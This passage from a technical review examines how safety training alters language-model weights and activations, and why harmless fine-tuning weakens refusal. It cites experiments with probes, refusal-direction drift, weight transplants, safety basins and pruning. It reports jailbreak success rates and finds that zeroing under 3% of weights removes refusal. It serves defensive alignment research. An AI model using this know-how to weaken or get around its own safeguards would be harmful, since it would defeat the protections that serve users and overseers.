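where W_IT is the matrix before safety training and W_ST is the matrix after it. This matrix sets the block's partition boundaries, so any change to it moves at least one of them. They didn't count gate flips or describe regions, so the readings in those terms below are interpretations. The units also use the smooth GELU, so a flip here is only a change of sign.

They found that the output of ΔW lies mostly in directions that the old matrix could not produce. This is partly because a matrix with 192 inputs can reach at most 192 of the 768 dimensions of the space of totals, so even a random vector in that space would have about 87% of its length outside the old matrix's range. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more informative, because the changes from instruction-only training lay much less outside that range than the changes from safety training did.

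Before safety training, the pre-activations for all possible inputs lie on a flat 192-dimensional sheet inside a 768-dimensional space. Most sign patterns of 768 units never occur on that sheet. Safety training moves the pre-activations off it, which could create activation patterns that no input produced before. But if they leave the sheet without changing sign, the regions stay the same and only the values inside them change.

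ΔW also affected unsafe inputs far more than safe ones, for which its effect was close to zero. A few input directions accounted for most of this. If one of them dominates, the total of unit i changes by approximately

Δz_i = σ u_i (v·x)

where v is the input direction to which ΔW responds, u_i is how strongly the change reaches unit i, and σ is its overall strength. The shift is large only for inputs with a large v·x, which here means unsafe ones.

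Such a change tilts a boundary. Suppose a unit's total was x1 − 0.5 and safety training adds 2·x2, where x2 is high for unsafe requests:

| Request | Old total | New total | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, (0.3, 0.01) | −0.2 | −0.18 | stays off |
| Unsafe, (0.3, 0.4) | −0.2 | 0.6 | switches on |
| Unsafe, (0.8, 0.4) | 0.3 | 1.1 | stays on |

The boundary pivots around the point (0.5, 0). It hardly moves near the safe request, but it crosses one unsafe request. The other unsafe request stays in its old region and gets a stronger activation. A weight change specialised for unsafe inputs can therefore work through flips, altered values, or both. Jain and colleagues found the same specialisation in the block's second matrix, which comes after the units and can't move their boundaries. So safety training probably doesn't work only by rearranging the block's regions.

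The results for real language models are less specific to safety training. The weight change (ΔW) from Llama-2 7B to its chat version also lay mostly outside the range of the old weights. But Meta didn't release a version with only instruction training, so this ΔW combines the effects of instruction training and safety training.

### One dominant direction and flatter maps

Safety training also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster. After DPO, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones. The safe cluster kept roughly the same shape throughout training.

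This dominant direction may differ from the refusal direction, because it describes how unsafe inputs vary among themselves, whereas the refusal direction runs between the centres of the safe and unsafe groups. The maps in the regions containing unsafe inputs may discard most of the differences between those inputs, either because many units are off or because the weights of active units cancel out. Those differences are of little use to a network that must give the same output for every unsafe input. The variance doesn't show which of the two mechanisms removes them.

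Jain and colleagues measured how steeply the model's top score changes when the input moves slightly. This measurement translates more directly into partition geometry, because in a ReLU network the gradient is a row of the region's matrix A_ω, which gives the slope of the local map. Safety training made the slope gentler for unsafe inputs and steeper for safe ones. DPO and unlearning had a stronger effect than supervised training.

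A gentle slope describes how the model responds to altered inputs, not altered weights, and it offered only partial protection even against altered inputs. After DPO, jailbreaks that paired a safe task with an unsafe one succeeded 31.5% of the time. The success rate was 97.2% for jailbreaks that mixed safe and unsafe objects, and 96.1% for those that used a task symbol missing from the safety data. The activations of successful jailbreaks resembled those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. Since the weights were the same for every input, these failures came from where the inputs' activations lay.

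### Moving gradually between the two models

If ΔW is responsible for refusal, adding it gradually should change unsafe inputs and leave safe ones alone. Jain and colleagues tested this with the weights

W_IT + αΔW

for values of α from 0 to 1.5. The clusters moved further apart as α grew, and they did the same along the line from Llama-2 7B to its chat version. For the model with supervised safety training, values above 1 made jailbreaks less successful at little cost on safe inputs. DPO and unlearning didn't show this benefit.

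In this experiment, if the input to a block stays fixed, each gate's total is z_i + αΔz_i. This is linear in α, so each gate flips at most once. For the unsafe request at (0.3, 0.4), the total starts at −0.2 and rises by 0.8 as α goes from 0 to 1, so the gate flips at α = 0.25. For the unsafe request at (0.8, 0.4), the gate never flips.

The clusters separate steadily, which fits gradual change within regions at least as well as a few decisive gate flips. But the curves average over many inputs, so they would hide a sudden change in any one input, and many small flips could also add up to a smooth curve. Recording each request's refusal score along the line, with and without frozen gates, would distinguish these possibilities. The line is also only one path back to the old weights, and benign fine-tuning may take a different one.

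### Copying weights between models

*Localizing Safety Alignment* covers the reverse operation, in which researchers copy parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs. One consists of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 28 layers, and its safety-trained version RealSafe-R1-7B. The other consists of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, and a safety-trained version called saferlhf_ultra_sft. They kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, up to 30 from each of three collections. They then replaced either all the attention matrices or all the MLP matrices, and counted refusals out of 30:

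| Model pair | Prompts | Attention copied | MLP copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| Qwen-based | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| Qwen-based | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| Llama-based | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Llama-based | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Llama-based | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

On a larger set of 100 harmful prompts for the Qwen-based pair, copying the MLP matrices produced 61 refusals and copying the attention matrices produced 8. Copying the MLP matrices also produced refusals on 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for attention. Part of the difference may be due to size, because the MLP blocks in Llama-3.1-8B have about four times as many weights as the attention blocks.

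To find out which layers matter, the researchers divided the MLP blocks into groups of four consecutive layers. They copied the group that produced the most refusals, then added the next most useful group, and so on. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but in both SGXSTest searches they tied with other groups on refusals and were chosen because they gave more safe answers of other kinds. In the Llama-based pair, no single group produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. On the larger set, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 refusals out of 100 and the next best group produced 11, compared with 61 from all the MLP blocks together. Refusal in these models seems to depend somewhat more on the middle layers, but it isn't confined to them.

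Adding more groups sometimes reduced refusals. On the larger set, six groups produced 64 refusals and all seven produced 61. That difference could easily be chance, because the models' answers were partly random, but refusals fell at some point in five of the six original searches. One possible reason is that a copied block receives vectors from layers that never trained with it. Those vectors can fall on different sides of the block's boundaries from the vectors it received in training, or elsewhere within the same regions.

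Other experiments suggest that attention plays a larger role in refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that support refusal in a reasoning model, mostly in its lower layers. Disabling them reduced refusal more than disabling random heads did. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a refusal direction measured at the output of attention worked as a defence in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, while one measured in the residual stream didn't.

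These results are compatible with the transplants because the two methods test different things. Copying weights shows which changes from safety training can restore refusal in the other model, while disabling a head shows what the finished model uses, including parts that existed before safety training. Joad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that base models already refuse some requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. Attention could therefore carry a refusal signal through weights that safety training hardly changed. The attention-only LoRA runs of Cao and colleagues also show that fine-tuning can weaken refusal without changing any MLP weights.

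*Localizing Safety Alignment* cautions that its method shows where safety-relevant information is stored, not how the model computes with it. In its experiments, three MLP matrices (the gate weights, the second input weights and the output weights) were always copied together. This is a problem for the partition account because only the gate weights set the block's own boundaries. Copying them separately from the other two would show whether refusal moves with the boundaries or with the rest of the block. But the gate weights of a SwiGLU block also determine how far each gate opens, so even if copying them alone transferred refusal, a frozen-gate test would still be needed to show that flips were responsible.

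## What moves when benign fine-tuning weakens refusal

When a model starts answering harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, its internal vectors may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may still separate them while the model refuses less often. The refusal rate doesn't show which has happened, so Cao and colleagues examined the vectors with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a vector.

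### Frozen probes on 138 models

The experiment used eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning each one with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using three random seeds per dataset, gave 120 models. Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on three of the datasets added 18 more. Every run lasted 200 steps. Another language model judged the answers to 288 harmful requests. Refusal counted as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 66 of the LoRA models and all 18 models with every weight trained.

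How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the type of data. Across the seven main chat models, LoRA training on the everyday instructions in Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, compared with 18 for Dolly and 15 for the programming tasks in Code-Alpaca. Mathematical word problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect, although the word problems raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied by chance, with two runs on the same model and dataset differing by up to 26 points.

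*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests one reason why fine-tuning on some harmless data weakens refusal. If a model initially tends to refuse a harmless request, training it on a helpful answer directly counters that tendency. In the experiment, 100 Alpaca requests were rewritten in four increasingly suspicious-sounding versions, each paired with the original answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6% of the mildest versions and 88% of the most extreme ones. It gave more harmful answers to new harmful requests after fine-tuning on the versions it had refused more often, while fine-tuning on the 100 original requests made no difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues weakened refusal by training on 1,600 ordinary Alpaca examples.

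For each layer of each original model, they trained a probe to separate 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. A probe retrained on each version would only show that the information is still there in some form, whereas a frozen probe tests whether the original way of reading it still works. They measured

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of scores within each group

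and divided the result for the fine-tuned model by the result for the original. This ratio is the probe's *retention*, and 1 means no change. Each model's figure is the median over roughly the second half of its layers.

### The end of the request and the start of the answer

The researchers applied the probes at two tokens. The first is the last token of the request, when the model has just processed the whole request. The second is the last of a few fixed chat-template tokens that follow the request and mark the start of the assistant's turn. At this token, the model computes the first word of its answer.

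Retention at the request's last token was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. As far as a linear probe can detect, these models still represented which requests are harmful.

At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the models with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. With its original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened models. It still scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 98% of the time, so the two groups had moved closer together but still overlapped little.

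Nearly all of this movement came from the harmful requests. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the request for instructions on robbing a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, and Llama answered it. After training on word problems, the same request was at 1.01, and Llama still refused. Harmless requests stayed where they were, so the cause can't be a constant shift that fine-tuning adds to every vector at that layer.

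Models that retained less separation generally showed a larger rise in harmful compliance. Across the 138 models, the rank correlation between retention and this rise was −0.87. Within each of the eight original models, every version with weakened refusal had lower retention than every version that kept its refusal intact. But a given retention doesn't correspond to a fixed compliance rate. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B retained only 0.42 to 0.50 although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while versions of Qwen3-32B that had become 11 to 20 points more compliant retained 0.57 to 0.76.

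The change also came early. In the 22 weakened LoRA runs that the researchers followed over time, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Retention ended at 0.45. We would expect this order if the internal change caused the behaviour, but some other early change could have produced both.

### Which harmful requests get through

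Within a fine-tuned model, the harmful requests that it answered had usually moved furthest. Their median position was 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. Three requests to the Alpaca version of Llama show how uneven the movement was:

| Request | Position before | Position after | Response after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for scraping email addresses | 0.65 | 0.01 | answers |
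| Stealing personal information | 0.97 | 0.99 | refuses |
| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria | 0.97 | 0.30 | declines, with a warning |

A low position makes an answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

Requests' positions before fine-tuning poorly predicted which ones the model would answer afterwards. They ranked an answered request below a refused one only 45% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Positions after fine-tuning did so 70% to 96% of the time. So the requests that lost refusal weren't simply those that had been closest to the line. For a future study of gate flips, this reduces the concern that borderline requests might have both more flips and more lost refusals. It doesn't remove that confound, because a probe score doesn't directly measure refusal.

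The uneven movement also rules out fine-tuning scaling all harmful scores down by the same factor, which would have narrowed their spread. The spread grew by a factor of 1.3, while the gap between the group averages fell to about half. Requests would move by different amounts if they passed through regions with different maps, as the partition account suggests, but also if attention picked up different information from each request.

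### A control for general disturbance

Some change at the template's last token is inevitable, because fine-tuning trains the model to produce new answers and the first word of each answer comes from there. To find out how much of the loss was specific to harmfulness, the researchers trained another set of probes to detect whether a request was longer than the median for its group. Here is the median retention at the template's last token for several ways of reading the vectors:

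| Readout | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen harmfulness probe | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Frozen request-length probe | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Original refusal direction | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Harmfulness probe retrained on each model | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning therefore disturbs the whole representation at this token, but the harmfulness probe's reading tracks refusal much more closely than the length probe's does. Retraining the probe recovers part of the loss, and in those cases the information is still present but encoded differently.

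The finding about the request's last token needs some qualification, since the original probes were almost perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other collections, the weakened models retained a median of 0.84 at the request's last token and 0.46 at the template's last token. The difference between the two positions remains, but the harmfulness reading at the request's last token is not fully preserved.

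The probe at the template's last token seems to track the model's inclination to refuse more than the harmfulness of the request. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to sound harmful, while the probe at the request's last token flagged 1% to 6%. A measure of inclination to refuse should fall when a model refuses less, so the correlation of −0.87 is less surprising than it looks. The reading at the request's last token survives fine-tuning, which is more informative.

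A probe can't show that the model uses the information it detects, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token.

### Evidence from interventions

Guo and colleagues swapped vectors between the two versions of their model. Swapping at the last layer restored 96.9% of the original refusal score, though a swap that late is bound to have a large effect.

Their analysis of the earlier layers is more informative. They converted each layer's vector into word scores as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to answer was stronger.

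Refusal was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on just 10 safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero. Starting each answer with an apology reduced compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The apology result is weaker evidence, because any model trained to predict text tends to continue an apology with a refusal.

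Guo and colleagues saw the largest effect at the last layer, while Cao and colleagues found the loss of separation by the middle of the network in five of their eight models. These results can both be right, because after one token's vector is replaced halfway through, the later layers still have their fine-tuned weights and still receive the fine-tuned vectors of all the other tokens, so they can undo much of the repair.

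*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) wrote the original refusal direction into the weights of a Llama-2-7b-chat model fine-tuned on medical data. This cut the success rate of GCG, an automated search for text that defeats refusal, from 31% to 4%. The later layers evidently still respond to the old direction. But the model already refused plain harmful requests before the edit, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker refusal direction had made it refuse less often.

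### Fixed MLP boundaries, moving requests

Training changed only the attention matrices in all 120 of Cao and colleagues' LoRA models, so no MLP boundary moved in its block's own input space. Refusal still weakened in 66 of these models.

The training recipe kept the MLP weights fixed, so their boundaries stayed fixed too. An MLP block with fixed weights can behave differently only if its input changes, so we can infer that the vectors for harmful requests shifted relative to those boundaries. No one measured whether the vectors crossed any boundaries, or whether any crossings affected refusal.

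The distances suggest that the vectors crossed many gate boundaries. In the weakened LoRA models, a typical vector at the template's last token moved by about 1.0 to 1.6 times the distance between the original harmful and harmless averages. Every layer has thousands of gates, so it would be surprising if none flipped. But vectors at this token also moved by a median of 0.84 times that distance in the models that kept refusal. At the request's last token, vectors in the weakened LoRA models moved by up to 1.4 times the distance, while the probe's separation stayed almost unchanged.

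So if movements of this size flip many gates, many of those flips probably don't weaken refusal. A change of region is therefore not enough to explain why refusal breaks. The partition account has to identify gates that switch when a harmful request moves towards the harmless side, and that lower the refusal score when they switch.

MLP outputs are a sensible place to look. In the weakened models, frozen probes retained a median of 0.37 on MLP outputs and 0.48 on attention outputs, and the MLP outputs lost more in the LoRA models too. But an unchanged block can lose this much without any gates flipping. Suppose a ReLU unit computes the request's position on the harmful–harmless scale minus 0.3. A harmless request at 0 leaves the unit off. A harmful request at 1 gives an output of 0.7, which falls to 0.2 if the request drifts to 0.5. The input gap has halved and the output gap has fallen by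 more than 70%, yet the unit has stayed on for the harmful request. The gate flips if the request drifts below 0.3, but by then most of the output has already gone.

The attention-only models would be good subjects for a frozen-gate test because fine-tuning leaves their MLP weights unchanged, so those weights can't account for any difference.

An explanation without gates also fits these results. Attention carries information from the request to the template's last token, and training changed exactly the weights that do this. Harmfulness remained readable at the request but became weaker at the last token, as it would if attention passed on less of it. The fully fine-tuned models show the same pattern, but their attention weights changed too. Cao and colleagues leave open how harmfulness at the request leads to the first word of the answer.

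### Drift of the refusal direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tried to prevent the internal change and checked whether refusal survived. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on a mixture of reasoning problems and Alpaca for ten passes through the data. They also applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, so the argument about fixed MLP boundaries applies to their models.

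The refusal direction, recalculated at each checkpoint, drifted from the original in all three models. Most of the drift came during the first pass, and it was strong in the deeper layers.

How far the refusal direction turns is a separate measurement from the gap along a frozen probe, because either can change without the other. Suppose the average vector is (0, 0) for harmless requests and (1, 0) for harmful ones. If fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (0.5, 0), the refusal direction hasn't turned, but the gap along the original direction is half as large. If the harmful average moves to (1, 1) instead, the refusal direction has turned by 45 degrees, but the gap along the original direction is unchanged.

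To limit the drift, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. For each answer token in the training data and each layer, the penalty is proportional to

| r·x_now − r·x_start |

where r is the original refusal direction, x_start is the token's vector before fine-tuning and x_now is its current vector. They tried a mild penalty throughout training, and a strong penalty in an extra early stage followed by ordinary fine-tuning. They also combined the early penalty with 1,000 safety examples. The table shows the average success rate of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, where any answer without a standard refusal phrase counts as a success:

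| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning problems stayed within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case, so the penalty didn't protect refusal just by preventing the models from learning.

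The researchers conclude that drift in the refusal direction is one of the main causes of lost refusals, but the Llama 3 results call for more caution. The penalties kept the direction closer to the original in all three models, yet the mild penalty hardly protected Llama 3. Either the remaining drift was enough to do the damage, or much of the damage had another cause. The safety examples also teach refusal directly, so the result in the last row can't be credited to the penalty alone. For Llama 2, the safety examples without any penalty gave 35.3%, which suggests that the penalty and the examples each contributed.

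Applying the mild penalty only at the last layer worked less well than applying it at every layer. For Llama 2, the attack success rate was 48.3% with the penalty at the last layer only and 28.8% with it at every layer. This fits the evidence that the change begins well before the last layer.

### Three ways to damage a refusal cone

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) separates three kinds of change that a single measure of drift can fail to distinguish. It describes refusal with several directions that form a cone. Let the columns of B be these directions in the original model, taken as mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and let h be the vector for a harmful request.

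- *Activation drift* means that harmful requests move away from the original refusal directions. One measure is ‖Bᵀh‖, the length of the part of h that lies along them. Another, called alignment, is that length divided by the length of h.
- *Change of the cone* means that the refusal directions themselves turn. If B_t holds the k directions calculated again after fine-tuning, the measure is 1 − ‖BᵀB_t‖_*/k, where ‖ ‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is 0 if the old and new directions span the same space and 1 if those spaces are perpendicular.
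- *Task interference* is the share of a training update's length that lies along the original refusal directions. It measures how far learning the new task pushes on refusal.

Their training method builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which keeps all of the model's weights fixed and learns small edits to its internal vectors as it runs. RefusalGuard adds a penalty on the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 1,000 steps:

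| Measure | Before | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Length along refusal directions (relative) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Change of the cone | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Task interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The column without the penalty extends the argument from attention-only LoRA. Edits to the vectors alone raised attack success to 41%, while every original weight in both the attention and MLP blocks stayed the same.

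The alignment figures are puzzling. A value of 0.91 means that the refusal directions contain about 83% of the squared length of a typical harmful request's vector, yet the paper's breakdown for this model has only four directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. These directions may partly capture large components that all prompts share, such as massive activations. If so, a fall in alignment needn't be specific to refusal.

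Most of the paper's main experiments deliberately attack the model by fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, but the paper also reports runs on harmless data. After ordinary LoRA training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions, attacks succeeded 33% to 40% of the time. With RefusalGuard, they succeeded 3.5% to 5.5% of the time, and accuracy on the new task was about two points lower. Because RefusalGuard both replaces LoRA with ReFT and adds the penalty, this comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The fall from 41% to 12% in the table is a fairer estimate of that effect.

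These LoRA results also differ from those of Cao and colleagues. Both groups fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same collection of word problems. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report 36% attack success on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while Cao and colleagues report 0.3% harmful compliance on requests drawn mostly from AdvBench. The training recipes and scoring methods differed, so knowing the dataset evidently isn't enough to predict how much fine-tuning will weaken refusal.

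### What a successful penalty says about cause

If preventing a change also preserves refusal, the change is a plausible cause of weakened refusal. The evidence is stronger here than for the probes, because the researchers intervened and accuracy on the new task mostly held up. But a penalty alters the whole course of training and the weights or edits it produces, so refusal might survive because of some other difference between the runs. A useful control would penalise movement along the same number of random directions, with the penalty tuned so that task accuracy falls by the same amount. If refusal survived only when the penalty covered the refusal directions, the causal claim would be much stronger.

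Even then, the experiment wouldn't show why the vectors moved. Attention could have passed on less information, MLP maps could have changed, or gates could have flipped in earlier layers. A penalty on the resulting vector opposes all of these changes.

The penalties narrow the search for relevant gates. With four refusal directions, RefusalGuard leaves the other 4,092 dimensions free, so vectors can still cross any boundary that depends mainly on those dimensions. Refusal largely survived, so such crossings were probably rare or mostly harmless. That leaves the gates that respond strongly to the refusal directions. The penalty makes these gates less likely to flip, but it also steadies the outputs of the units that stay on. Its success therefore doesn't show whether gate flips or changes within a region caused the lost refusals.

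## Explanations in weight space: safety basins, sensitive directions and curvature

Penalties on a model's internal vectors can protect refusal, but fine-tuning changes the weights. Another group of explanations treats all of a model's weights as one point in a space with one dimension per weight, without considering gates. Fine-tuning moves the point, and refusal weakens if it moves too far or in a dangerous direction. "Small" then needs a definition, because a change can be small overall and still move the point far enough in a dangerous direction to weaken refusal.

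### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how much a model's weights can change at random before it stops refusing harmful requests. They drew a random direction in weight space, scaled it in each layer to the length of that layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and added α times the result to the model's weights. An α of 0.1 therefore changes each layer by 10% of its length. For values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

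In chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, attack success stayed near its original level over a range of α, then rose sharply, almost in a single step. This range is called the *safety basin*. It also appeared with two random directions combined, with a second set of requests, and with a classifier in place of the phrase list. The basin was wider in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

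Gibberish counts as a successful attack under the phrase list, and Llama 2 stopped writing fluently once α passed about 0.4 in either direction. But refusal can fail well before that. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but began writing a guide to spreading computer viruses. At α = 0.25 along the same line, it still refused to write the guide, but wrongly answered that the arithmetic problem lacked information.

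These two altered models are hard for the partition account to explain. Suppose each unit's totals are normally distributed around zero and its weights are no better aligned with its input than random weights. A random change of relative size α then flips a share arctan(α)/π of the gates in a layer, which is about 8% for α = 0.25. Llama-2-7B has roughly 350,000 MLP gates per token, so about 27,000 would change sign, even before counting changes passed on from earlier layers. The expected number is the same for −0.25, yet one model refused and the other didn't. The estimate is rough and the comparison uses a single request, but it suggests that the number of flips matters much less than which gates flip, if flips matter at all.

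The width of the basin also depends on the prompt. Peng and colleagues summarise a basin by subtracting the attack success percentage from 100 and averaging over the altered models. For an early Mistral model, removing the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) lowered this average from 74 to 21, even though the original weights and the changes made to them were the same.

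They propose using the average to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded 85% of the time on Llama 2 and 89% on Vicuna. The higher-scoring model did withstand fine-tuning better, but a four-point difference between two models is weak support.

### A step in the network or in the scoring

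With yes-or-no scoring, each request switches from refused to answered at one α, even if its refusal score falls smoothly. For the average over 80 requests to drop suddenly, most of the requests have to switch at about the same α. Suppose every score falls by 1 for each 0.1 increase in α, and a request switches when its score reaches 0. If the scores start between 1.8 and 2.2, all the refusals disappear between α = 0.18 and 0.22. If they start between 0.5 and 3.5, the refusal rate declines gradually from α = 0.05 to 0.35.

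Peng and colleagues saw no such step in three tests of general knowledge, and concluded that the basin is specific to safety. But in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when they marked each generated answer right or wrong. The curves were smooth when they instead used the probabilities that the model assigned to answers. They attribute Peng and colleagues' result to this difference in scoring.

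They still argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because altered models inside it often worded their answers differently but still got them right, even when they always chose the most likely next token. This rules out unchanged text as the explanation for the basin, but a threshold on the final answer would also allow the wording to vary.

Model size is better evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain the basins. With the same right-or-wrong scoring, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had a smooth curve, while larger models had clear basins. Larger models may have safety margins that are wider and more similar across questions. Guo and colleagues' refusal score, which compares refusal words with compliance words, could test the role of scoring for harmful requests. If the score declines smoothly with α while the refusal rate drops suddenly, the step comes from the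 threshold. Even a sudden drop in the score wouldn't show that gates were responsible, since attention can also change abruptly.

### Random directions and trained directions

Robustness to random weight changes is weak evidence of robustness to training. In a space with seven billion dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/84,000 of its length along any one chosen direction. A random change 10% as long as the model's weight vector therefore moves the model by only about 0.00012% of that vector's length along a particular sensitive direction. A fine-tuning change of 0.1%, aimed along that direction, would move it more than 800 times as far.

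Chen and colleagues searched for the worst possible direction, and every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried along it. Fine-tuning directions fell between this worst case and random directions. To test them, they took the weight changes from three kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B and scaled each one up or down. Along the change to the model's official long-context version, refusal was about as stable as along random changes of the same size. The basin was narrower along the change from one pass over Alpaca. Along the change from ten steps on harmful data, refusal collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

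They also derive a guarantee from the basin. Add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and let p be the average share of harmful requests that the noisy model handles safely. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance D, the noisy fine-tuned model handles at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

of them safely, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. This holds for any fine-tuning, including a deliberate attack. For Qwen2.5-7B they establish a basin with σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, so the guarantee falls to 50% at D = 0.0038. The noise itself has a total length of about 250. A single training step that changes every weight by just 0.00001 has a length of about 0.84, over 200 times the distance at which the guarantee reaches 50%. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and for ordinary fine-tuning it is practically empty.

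### The narrow basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared two specific directions. The *alignment direction* runs from a base model's weights to those of its chat version. The harmful direction is the weight change from fine-tuning the chat model on harmful examples. The table gives the largest relative change at which each model stayed safe:

| Direction | Llama 2 | Qwen 2 | Gemma 2 |
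|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment direction | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

The basin is 13 to 67 times narrower along the harmful direction. The measure uses the safer of the two ways along each line, so it doesn't imply that both ways along the alignment direction are equally safe. Moving far enough backwards along that direction leads to the base model, which has no safety training.

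Yang and colleagues go further and claim that changes perpendicular to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones. This can't be right as a general rule, because almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found random changes relatively safe. Yang and colleagues support their claim by reporting an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 between the harmful and alignment directions, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But two random directions among seven billion weights should have a similarity of around 0.00001, so 0.0006 isn't unusually small. The harmful direction differs from random ones because it comes from training on harmful data.

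Their method, also called AsFT, penalises the part of a weight change that lies outside the alignment direction. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples from a news classification task, after replacing a tenth of them with harmful examples. AsFT cut the share of harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy. Without harmful examples in the data, ordinary fine-tuning produced only 2.4% harmful answers and AsFT 1.6%, so this test provides little evidence about benign fine-tuning.

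Nearly all of a typical weight change lies outside any single direction, so penalising the part outside the alignment direction may work mostly by keeping the whole change short. Penalising only the part along the alignment direction didn't help, but that part is probably tiny anyway. A penalty on the full length of the change would be a more informative control.

### Whether refusal has weights of its own

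If refusal depended on a separate set of weights, protecting those weights should protect refusal. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such a set in Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight matters for refusing harmful requests and for following everyday instructions, then selected weights that matter for refusal but not for everyday instructions. Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero removed nearly all refusals. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

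The weights that matter for refusal aren't completely separate from those that everyday tasks need. Removing the weights that mattered most for refusal, whether or not everyday tasks also needed them, reduced accuracy to about 35%. Setting a weight to zero is also a drastic change to that weight, even if the model has billions of others.

Wei and colleagues then froze the most safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. With 50 examples, attack success rose to 91% whether they froze none of the weights or 48% of them, and freezing 67% only lowered it to 85%. Freezing helped more with ten examples, where attack success fell from 53% to 23% when they froze the most weights. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the safety mechanism. The frozen weights could also be receiving different vectors from the layers before them. Either way, fine-tuning doesn't necessarily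 have to change the weights that refusal needs to break it.

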